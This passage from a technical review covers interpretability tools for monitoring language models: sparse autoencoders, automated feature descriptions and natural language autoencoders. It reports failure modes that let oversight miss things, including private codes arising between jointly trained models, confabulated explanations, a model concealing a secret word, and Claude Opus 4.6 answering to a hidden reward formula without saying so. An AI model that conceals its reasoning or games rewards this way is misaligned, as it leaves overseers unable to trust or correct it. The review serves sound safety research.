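where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both concepts are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the broader one is. In their simulation, the broader concept occurred on 25% of inputs and the narrower one on 5%, so the average falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. (If every decoder direction must have length 1, a common constraint, the saving shrinks to about 0.03 but doesn't disappear.) The SAE they trained on these inputs did learn the absorbed solution, while independent concepts gave one clean feature each.

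With absorption, features can encode information that their labels don't state. The active features for "short" still encode that the word starts with S, since the decoder recovers this perfectly. But a person reading the labels finds no "starts with S" and concludes that the word starts with some other letter.

The example comes from a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google DeepMind. One of its features looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fires instead. That feature is about a fifth as aligned with the S direction as the main one, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. To test whether this contribution matters, Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" feature while the model was naming the word's first letter. Removing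 it hurt the model's answer far more than removing any other feature, and the effect disappeared if they first took the S component out of the feature.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it only counts cases where the main feature doesn't activate at all and a single other feature clearly takes its place. These gaps are a serious problem for monitoring. A feature labeled "deception" could activate on every example a researcher checks and still miss a specific kind of deception that has its own narrower feature in the dictionary.

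### Preserving the output instead of the activation

Braun and colleagues also ran the cleanest available comparison of objectives, because they kept the architecture fixed and changed only what the SAE had to preserve. Their end-to-end SAE has the same encoder and decoder, but its rebuilt activation $\hat h$ replaces $h$ inside the target model, and the remaining layers run as usual. If $y$ is the model's normal distribution over the next token and $\hat y$ is the distribution after the replacement, the loss is

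$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat y,y)+\lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

This KL term measures how well the SAE preserves the model's predictions and is unrelated to the penalty that keeps a text explainer's wording natural. The target model's parameters stay frozen. Because a model might produce the same output through different computations, a third version adds the squared error between the original and new activations at all later layers.

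They trained all three versions on about 400 million tokens of web text, with 46,080 dictionary entries for activations of 768 numbers. For a close comparison, they picked three SAEs at layer 6 that raised GPT-2 small's prediction loss, normally 3.139, by similar amounts:

| What the SAE preserves | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
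| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

An SAE trained to preserve outputs should be better at it, so the interesting result is the size of the gap. More than half of the standard SAE's active features were unnecessary for the same predictions. A larger dictionary and twice as much training data did not noticeably help the standard SAE. Some of its extra features drew distinctions that may matter little for predicting the next token. For example, it had separate features for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "posted by", while the third version had broader ones.

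The output-only SAE needed fewer features, but its rebuilt activations at layer 6 had on average only 31% of the original length. This does little harm to the output because later layers rescale their inputs. The activations at later layers also differed much more from the originals. When Braun and colleagues retrained this SAE from a different random seed, it learned quite different features, whereas the other two versions learned similar ones each time. Many different dictionaries can evidently produce the same outputs, so the output alone doesn't determine which features the model uses. This is direct evidence against the assumption that identical predictions imply identical reasoning, which Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many tests of faithfulness. Adding the later activations to the loss removed most of the instability across seeds and kept most of the reduction in features.

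End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, and later work has mostly tried to get its benefits with less compute. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) trains on squared error almost to the end and adds the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical run. This slightly exceeded the gains of full end-to-end training. The squared error stays in the loss because training on the KL term alone tends to make the reconstruction worse. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* instead adjusts the language model to suit a finished SAE. This reduces the extra prediction loss by 30% to 55%, but the SAE then describes a slightly different model from the one people wanted to understand.

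"The output" can also mean the model's predictions at different tokens. For two of its baselines, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) trains one SAE to preserve predictions at the tokens whose activations it replaces, and another to preserve predictions at the tokens that follow. A feature that affects only what the model writes several words later would matter for the second SAE's objective but not the first's.

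### Results on practical tasks

Better reconstruction at the same sparsity doesn't guarantee a more useful dictionary. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied whether SAEs help detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. They expected SAE features to generalize better than raw activations, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

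Instead, a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the raw activation's numbers, separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set well. Classifiers with about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

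They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the originals. The score fell by only 0.0018 on held-out prompts of the familiar kind but by 0.048 on the new kind. The reconstruction had therefore lost information that mattered mainly on the new prompts.

Smith and colleagues are cautious about blaming the SAEs for this result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly here. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because they had helped to clean the data. One of the best features for telling the two classes apart detected question marks, which led the researchers to discover that only the harmless examples contained questions. Without that discovery, the linear probe might have relied on question marks as well.

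*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simple baselines matched SAEs, even at spotting spurious correlations and poor data, where SAEs had first looked promising. Their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. Their work is not fully independent of Smith and colleagues' study, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Smith and colleagues do, however, cite an Anthropic study that found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biological misuse, though they doubt the advantage would hold up against stronger probes.

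The DeepMind team then gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behavior, saw some promise in using them to audit models, and considered Matryoshka SAEs, which modify the training loss, real progress against absorption. Other researchers have continued to work on SAEs. In 2026, the feature-browsing site Neuronpedia listed SAEs for recent open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov showed in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* that training can reuse a fairly small store of activations without losing reconstruction quality or interpretability. SAEs remain common and are coming to need fewer resources to train, but the case for them now depends more on their use in exploration than on accurate detection.

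### Describing a feature by its inputs

The decoder uses only a feature's number and strength, so swapping the written descriptions of two features would not change the reconstruction error. Any accuracy in the descriptions must therefore come from a different objective.

The standard method scores a description by how well it predicts when the feature fires. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) developed it for neurons, the individual units of a network, but it also works for SAE features. GPT-4 reads texts on which the neuron fires strongly and writes a description. A simulator, also GPT-4, reads the description and a new text and predicts the neuron's activity on each token. The score measures how closely these predictions match the real activity. In the general formula, $c$ is the new text and $t$ is the neuron's activity on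 it.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the descriptions of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons scored poorly, although more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, trained models for both roles. They trained the model that writes descriptions to imitate earlier top-scoring ones. For each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they then sampled 25 descriptions and kept the one with the highest score. For one neuron that fires on fragments such as "stab" and "LAB", the candidates included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of fragments containing "ab", which scored 0.86. A reader who saw only a few of the texts that most strongly activate the neuron might have accepted either description.

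On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The automatic method made more attempts per neuron than the human, who tried about three descriptions, and this may account for some of the lead. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator can learn a private code, meaning associations between wording and activity that people can't follow. To check for this, they replaced the simulator with a larger model that had no such training. The scores fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the human's, so a private code probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

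This kind of scoring barely penalizes descriptions that are too broad. Choi and colleagues tested each description on the 20 texts where the feature was most active and five random ones. If a feature fires on "bleach" only when "ammonia" is nearby, the description "mentions of bleach" would still correctly predict its activity in the top 20 texts. The random texts would rarely mention bleach, so leaving out the ammonia condition would barely lower the score.

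Averages over a whole dictionary can hide worse problems. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most features detect particular pairs of adjacent tokens, while a few uninterpretable features do the rest of the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent, so they recommend weighting each feature by how often it fires.

### Describing a feature by its effects

Even a perfect prediction of when a feature fires doesn't show what effects the feature has. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions by intervening on the neurons and found that even the most confident descriptions had little or no causal support.

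*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares descriptions based on a feature's inputs with descriptions based on its outputs. One feature fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, so a description based on its inputs would be "business competition". Amplifying the feature makes the model favor words about war, so a description based on its outputs would be "war". The input-based description would therefore mislead someone who amplified the feature to get more text about business. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

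They scored descriptions in two ways:

- **By inputs:** A language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five produce higher average activity.
- **By outputs:** The target model writes text with the feature amplified, and again with each of two random features amplified. The description passes if a judge model matches it to the right set, which guessing would achieve a third of the time.

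Descriptions based on inputs generally did better on the input test and worse on the output test. For SAE features in Gemma 2's residual stream, they passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for descriptions based on the words that a feature's direction most directly promotes. The clearest example is the neuron descriptions from Choi and colleagues, which were selected for their ability to predict firing. They passed the input test 89.8% of the time, the best result of any method on those neurons, but did worse than the output-based descriptions on the output test.

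The two kinds of description often agree. Among 100 features whose descriptions passed both tests, Gur-Arieh and colleagues judged 41 pairs similar. In 23 pairs the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, in another 23 the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in 13 they had no clear relation. Giving the describing model both kinds of evidence usually produced the best results on both tests.

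Output descriptions can also help researchers find new inputs that activate a feature. Some SAE features, called dead features, never fire on any text in a large collection. Prompts built from the output descriptions activated 62% of the dead features in the main stream, but only 9.1% of those in the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. However, the output test gives noisy results. The descriptions also come from lists of words, so they work badly for a feature that tracks something without a natural word for it, such as a token's position in the text.

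## Reconstruction through written text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has to rebuild an activation from a written explanation alone, so its reconstruction error depends on the explanation, whereas a wrong label does not affect an SAE's reconstruction error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026. They credit Slava Chalnev with independently developing a similar method, Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles, which Chalnev described that March. "Cycle-consistent" means, as in CycleGAN, that translating an activation into text and back should return the original. Like an NLA, Chalnev's method pairs a model that writes the text with one that rebuilds the activation, and it begins with supervised training and continues with reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. The Anthropic team applied the idea to much larger models and tested it as an auditing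 tool.

### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

The verbalizer is a full copy of the target model. A language model normally first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each input token. The verbalizer's prompt is a request to describe a vector, and it contains one placeholder token. The activation, scaled by a constant, replaces that token's embedding. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages without access to the text that produced the activation.

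The reconstructor is also a copy of the target model, but it stops at the layer the activation came from, usually about two-thirds of the way through. It reads the explanation inside a fixed prompt. A learned affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector, then turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the activations of a model that has just read a description are in a different region of activation space from those of a model reading the original text, and that the map moves activations from the first region to the second.

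With $\pi_\phi$ for the verbalizer and $R_\theta$ for the reconstructor, the loss is

$$\mathcal L(\phi,\theta)=\mathbb E_{h}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\,\|h-R_\theta(z)\|^2\,\big].$$

Training first rescales every activation to the same length. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the original vector and its reconstruction both have a fixed length, the error reduces to $2(1-\cos)$, where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between them. The error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, 2 for one at right angles to the original, and 4 for one in the opposite direction.

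Each training step samples explanations for a batch of activations, then updates the verbalizer and the reconstructor in parallel. The verbalizer's update uses the reconstructor as a fixed scorer. No gradient passes between the two models, but each adapts to the other over many steps. Selectors and predictors that were also trained in this way developed punctuation codes.

The verbalizer's actual reward uses the logarithm of the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added it because Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, occasionally produces activations far longer than the rest, which caused a few very large errors. Rescaling has since removed that problem, but the logarithm still affects what the verbalizer learns. Suppose four explanations of one activation have errors of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 1.25. If the reward is minus the error, their GRPO advantages are about 0.69, 0.58, 0.46 and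 −1.73, so the best and third-best explanations differ by only 0.23. If the reward is minus the logarithm of the error, the advantages are about 0.86, 0.55, 0.29 and −1.70, and that difference grows to 0.57. The logarithm therefore rewards small improvements more among texts that already reconstruct well.

This pressure may make the writing worse. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower and some test scores fell slightly, but the explanations were much better written and more coherent at the same reconstruction quality.

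### Where the English comes from

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. This definition doesn't require readable English, so the readability has to come from the setup, mainly from a warm start.

Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because a language model is not trained to take activations from its own middle layers as input in place of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training on summaries. They cut snippets of text at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text up to that token. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Opus is given the text but not the activation, so its summaries are informed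 guesses about what the activation contains.

The instructions to Opus shape these guesses. Opus is instructed to list the four or five features most useful to a language model for predicting the next tokens, with the last item describing the very end of the text. One snippet on Korean history ended partway through the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Opus wrote, among other things, that the title needed completing, that the narrative was moving on to the next day's cabinet meeting, and that direct quotations would probably follow. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases into the explanations. They tried to limit the bias by using mostly web-style text for this stage, since Opus might have stronger preconceptions about how an assistant thinks during a chat.

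The style of the summaries persists through the later training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, repeated the procedure on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but asked for only two or three features per summary. Their published examples have three passages each, while Anthropic's have four or five, and in both sets the last passage tends to open with the words "Final token". So when an explanation describes what the model predicts will come next, it does so because of the instructions to Opus, and the reward can only influence which prediction the verbalizer mentions.

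The KL penalty preserves this style. Šekrst and Geld point out that it compares the verbalizer with its own distribution at the end of the warm start. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ therefore already writes Claude-style summaries of activations, and after a warm start on another kind of summary, the penalty would presumably preserve a different style. Bazzani and Mossing set the penalty's coefficient to 0.01 and sampled about a million explanations over 500 training steps.

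Failed runs provide the clearest evidence that reconstruction and readability are separate. In some early experiments without the warm start, the verbalizer's text gradually became garbled while reconstruction kept improving, so the reconstructor had learned to use text that people could not understand. The safeguards prevent this collapse, but writing quality still declined steadily during training in the final NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find this unsurprising because they never rewarded good writing.

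### What improved during training

The standard measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It compares the NLA's error with the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If activations of length 1 have an average squared distance of 0.8 from their mean, an FVE of 0.7 corresponds to an average squared error of 0.24, or a typical cosine similarity of 0.88 between the original and the reconstruction.

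The warm start alone usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of steps by about the same factor. For Gemma 3 27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

FVE also rose in the garbled runs, so a rising FVE doesn't show that readers learn more from the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore built five tests in which the setup determines the right answer, and graded whether the explanations revealed it. In one test, a transcript contains about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square either always marks the correct option or always marks a wrong one, and the explanations should reveal which.

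Scores rose during training for all three Claude models studied, Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but some gains were small. On a classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%, so nearly all of its ability on that test came from imitating summaries. The gain may have been small because the activation lacked the missing information, the test was too noisy, or the information is hard to put into words. The Opus NLA also had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five tests. The target models differ too much for a clean comparison, but a higher FVE on one model doesn't guarantee more informative explanations than a lower FVE on another.

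These tests were meant to compare stages of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect a language model with access to the full input to do well on all of them, so the scores don't show that anyone needs an NLA to get these answers.

Bazzani and Mossing tracked a wider set of tests over 12 training runs and found that better reconstruction stopped helping on some of them. Scores on every test improved greatly in the first 100 steps. Some tests, such as recovering a secret word that a model had learned to conceal, kept improving for most of the run. Scores on two others fell while the reconstruction reward continued to rise. One of these measured how well the explanations revealed when a passage of prose was written, and the other measured whether they mentioned a plausible method for a math problem that the model had just solved without writing out its working.

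Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information may be in the activation but contribute too little to reconstruction, so that other content displaces it. Suppose, for example, that the topic of the bleach question accounts for 0.30 of the activation's squared length and the coming refusal for 0.01, in directions orthogonal to each other and to everything else. Leaving out the refusal then adds about 0.01 to the error, which lowers FVE by roughly 0.0125 in the example above. A verbalizer with limited space would score better by using those words to describe the topic in more detail, although an auditor would care far more about the refusal. The same tradeoff applies to an SAE with limited room, but in an NLA it recurs with every explanation.

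A test by Blasi Núñez and colleagues bears on whether the verbalizer only guesses at the source text and describes its guess. They ran the released NLAs for four open models on vectors that no text had produced. They took the activation for one word, subtracted a second and added a third, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and counted how often the explanation named the word that completes the analogy. With activations taken at the position of the word itself, 80% to 87% of explanations named the answer, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. The rate was still 77% to 82% for analogies where the third word's activation alone never produced the answer. This is good evidence that the explanations depend fairly systematically on the vector's direction, though single words are easier to describe than a plan or a suspicion.

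### Rewritten and copied text

Joint training could also have produced a private code between the two models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by rewriting explanations and measuring how much FVE the reconstructor lost. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their passages and translating them into French caused only small losses, which did not grow during training. Translation should have removed any information carried by the exact words, their order or the punctuation. The team concludes that there is little evidence of such a code, but expects that enough further training would produce one.

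The conclusion is reasonable for codes that depend on the wording. But the tests used the same reconstructor throughout, so they would have missed any code that a paraphrase preserves, such as writing "French" to mean Spanish.

Two other rewrites did reduce FVE substantially, and the drop may have grown late in training. One removed contradictory claims to make the explanation more coherent, and the other compressed it to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected both drops, since both rewrites delete information. But contradictory claims can't all be true, so if removing them makes the reconstruction worse, some of their value must come from something other than literal truth. An explanation that calls the same speaker a doctor in one passage and a nurse in another might lead the reconstructor to a vector between the two, which could be closer to the original than either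 claim alone would produce. A person reading the same explanation would learn at best that the speaker has something to do with medicine.

An explainer can also score well without explaining anything by copying the input. The reconstructor consists of the target model's own early layers, so feeding it the original text should produce something close to the original activation. NLA explanations sometimes quote whole sentences from the source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that complete copying is impossible, because explanations have fewer than 500 tokens and many activations come from longer texts.

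However, a verbalizer doesn't need to copy everything, because the last few words may be enough for a good reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the source text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. This is within the range Anthropic reports for finished NLAs, though on a different target model.

The standard NLA's explanations nevertheless shared an average of only 2.8 consecutive tokens with the source. A variant that received the activations of 12 neighboring tokens, instead of one, copied an average of 11.2 and reached an FVE of about 0.8. The verbalizer quotes at length when it has enough detail about the exact wording, which a single activation probably doesn't contain. The variant did about as well as the standard NLA on most tests, so the copying had not yet displaced much other information. But copied phrases still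 use space in the explanation to repeat text the reader already has.

### Editing a planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the opposite of a rewrite test, changing what an explanation claims and checking whether the target model's behavior changed to match. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it typically completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit many times. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, as earlier work had found in Claude Haiku 3.5.

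To test this, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

$$\Delta=R_\theta(z_{\text{edited}})-R_\theta(z_{\text{original}})$$

They then added this direction to the model's real activation at the line break and let the model continue:

$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

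The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the push relative to the activation's length. From $\alpha=0.5$ upward, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. One edited couplet ended "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The method succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

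The team suggests that the failures may have occurred because the plan matters more at another layer, the plan is spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction is too rough. A stricter version of the test replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, rescaled to the original length. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse". The NLA used on Haiku 3.5 was trained at the layer where the earlier work had located the planning, so the choice of layer probably explains part of the problem.

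The experiment is good evidence that "rabbit" and "mouse" have something close to their ordinary meaning for the reconstructor. When "rabbit" was changed to "mouse" in the text, the reconstructor produced a direction that moved the target model from rabbits to mice. The edit would be unlikely to have this effect if "rabbit" were a code word for something unrelated.

A successful edit is much weaker evidence that the original explanation was true. The direction $\Delta$ depends only on the two texts and the reconstructor, and the experimenters choose how strongly to add it. If the model had planned no rhyme and the verbalizer had mentioned a rabbit by mistake, the same edit would give the same $\Delta$, and adding it could still make the model write about a mouse. The model's choice of "rabbit" without intervention is better evidence for the plan, as is the earlier work on Haiku.

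Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognize that the edit may simply promote the word "mouse", so they ran a second experiment that avoided naming the desired outcome. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. The team takes this as evidence that the explanation captures a belief the model holds before it chooses a number.

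Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading. The difference vector may act like an extra line in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. The state would then affect the choice, but it could equally be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs, and the experiment can't distinguish between these. The behavior also depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

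An explanation is easier to check when it implies something that can be verified outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Explanations from five such conversations mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other languages. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data contained questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples. The training data confirmed the general theme of the explanations, but not their individual sentences.

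The rhyme explanation shows how much such a check can miss. Besides mentioning the rabbit, it quoted a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a sentence about wearing a white jacket, neither of which appears in the prompt. Both the original and the edited explanation contained these inventions, so their effects should largely cancel out in $\Delta$, and the steering would probably have worked about as well if the quotes had been real.

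## Why an explanation can reconstruct well and still be false

The invented quotations in the rhyme explanation are typical of NLAs. Their explanations often contain confabulations, meaning fluent claims that the source text contradicts or doesn't support. The same explanations still allow a good reconstruction of the activation, which can look like evidence that they are accurate. The inference from good reconstruction to accuracy has four steps:

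1. The reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the text.
2. The text therefore carries information about the activation.
3. The reconstructor gets that information from what the claims say.
4. The claims are therefore true.

FVE measures the first step, and the second follows from the information bound. The third step is an assumption about how the reconstructor works, and most of the relevant experiments test it. The fourth step would be doubtful even if the third were right, because a false claim can still be close to the truth.

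Suppose a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty mentions one of its kings. The dynasty accounts for 0.09 of the activation's squared length and the king for 0.01, in directions orthogonal to each other and to everything else. Leaving both out adds 0.10 to the reconstruction error. Naming the wrong king of the right dynasty adds only 0.02, with 0.01 for the missing king and 0.01 for the invented one. The false claim therefore earns most of the reward available for the true one, even if the reconstructor takes every word literally. A verbalizer that can't tell which king the passage mentions would do slightly better to name only the dynasty, for an error of 0.01. But Claude Opus 4.5 was instructed in the warm start to be specific and include examples from the text, and the KL penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving away from that style.

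### Themes and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked which kinds of claims tend to be true by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims in the explanations that could be checked against each text and judged whether they were true. Claims about themes were judged true much more often than specific claims. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, who studied the effect of the warm start on NLAs in 2026, put the figures at 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. For example, one explanation mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the official annals of the Joseon dynasty, but the text was about Korean historical records and did not include that work.

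The Anthropic team then deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error. Deleting a true claim raised the error more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. The example of the wrong king predicts this order. The result gives the third step some support, since true claims would hardly matter more if their ordinary meaning played no part. But the differences were too noisy on individual texts to show which claims to believe.

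Repetition is a more practical guide to whether a claim is true. The team ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim in the final token's explanation was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the explanations of earlier tokens. This makes sense if inventions vary from token to token while the real content of the passage persists. Checking for repetition would not expose a mistake that the verbalizer makes every time it receives a certain kind of activation.

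### The influence of the warm start

Zhang and Turner retrained the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using Anthropic's code and changing only the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start. In the first experiment, they added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The verbalizer learned to end every explanation with this sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 of about 780 steps. In the second experiment, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries, for example by comparing a list of shops to the city's merchant networks. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of explanations after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

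These explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation uses up tokens without helping the reconstructor. Reinforcement learning therefore removes such a sentence, whether or not it is true.

False statements can still support good reconstruction if they vary with the text. In the third experiment, Claude was instructed to make every statement in its summaries false but related to the text. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. After the warm start, the NLA trained on these summaries had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one trained on normal summaries. Reinforcement learning then raised these scores to 0.68 and 0.70. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in explanations of 1,000 new texts, it found 99.3% of the first NLA's claims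 untrue of the text, compared with 92.4% of the second's.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, takes this as a sign that training on reconstruction doesn't select against false claims. The KL penalty probably contributed too, because its reference model in this run had learned to write falsehoods.

Zhang and Turner suggest two ways in which false explanations could reconstruct so well. First, a few true fragments could account for most of the reconstruction, with the other claims contributing little. Even when instructed to make everything up, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the falsehoods could follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent similar things about similar texts,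 the reconstructor can learn which inventions go with which texts. The false claims would then contribute a lot to the reconstruction, even though they describe the text incorrectly.

The experiment covers one small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents, and even its normal NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. But it shows that two NLAs can have nearly the same FVE while one makes about ten times as many true claims as the other.

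### Claims that the reconstruction depends on

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims by changing them. If $z$ is an explanation and $z_{\neg c}$ is the same explanation with claim $c$ replaced by a false alternative, the test computes

$$\Delta(c)=r(z)-r(z_{\neg c}).$$

The score $r$ is the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction, rescaled so that 0 corresponds to mismatched pairs and 1 to a perfect reconstruction. A claim $c$ is grounded if changing it makes the reconstruction noticeably worse, meaning that $\Delta(c)$ exceeds a threshold.

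On web text, the explanations from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had an average score of 0.84. Dingeto tested 1,517 of their specific claims and found that 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, 4.2% at 0.02, and 1.6% at 0.10. These measurements depended heavily on careful editing, since an earlier language model used for the edits often rewrote the surrounding text too, which inflated the apparent rate about sevenfold.

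The 2% figure is a lower bound. In a control where the activation was known to encode a certain topic, the method detected it only 28% of the time. Explanations also repeat facts, so changing one mention may have little effect if others remain. The test detected no dependence on the other 98% of claims, but this doesn't show that they are false or useless.

The general meaning of an explanation matters a lot to the reconstruction, even though hardly any single specific claim does. Paraphrasing the explanations lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.75, and removing words such as "the" and "of" lowered it to 0.72, but removing the content words lowered it to 0.04. Part of the reason specific claims matter so little is that the activation contains few specifics. Linear probes trained to recover specific facts from single activations succeeded only about 6% of the time after correcting for chance,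 compared with 18% for the general topic. When the verbalizer names a person or a date, the activation may therefore contain little information to support it.

### Private codes in a toy world

To test whether NLAs develop private codes, Dingeto used texts whose true content was known exactly. A small language model learned to write template stories with five variable parts: a character's name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLA received an activation taken after the first three parts and before the last two, so the activation couldn't contain the activity or the ending. The verbalizer had still learned to state all five parts.

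One story was about Mia, who carried a compass in a forest. The explanation scored 0.94, although only the name was right:

| Part of the story | Truth | Claim | Loss in score when the claim changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false claims and hardly at all on the one true claim. The false claim "paint" mattered most, although the activation came from before the activity and could not reveal it. The verbalizer must have been using the word to convey something else.

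Codes of this kind appeared in all five runs of standard training, across two types of story. In the parts of the story that carried a code, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 30 to 80 percentage points. Swapping in an independent reconstructor confirmed that the codes were private, as the share of grounded claims in those parts fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The new reconstructor still depended on the true claims that had been grounded before, so it wasn't simply a worse reconstructor.

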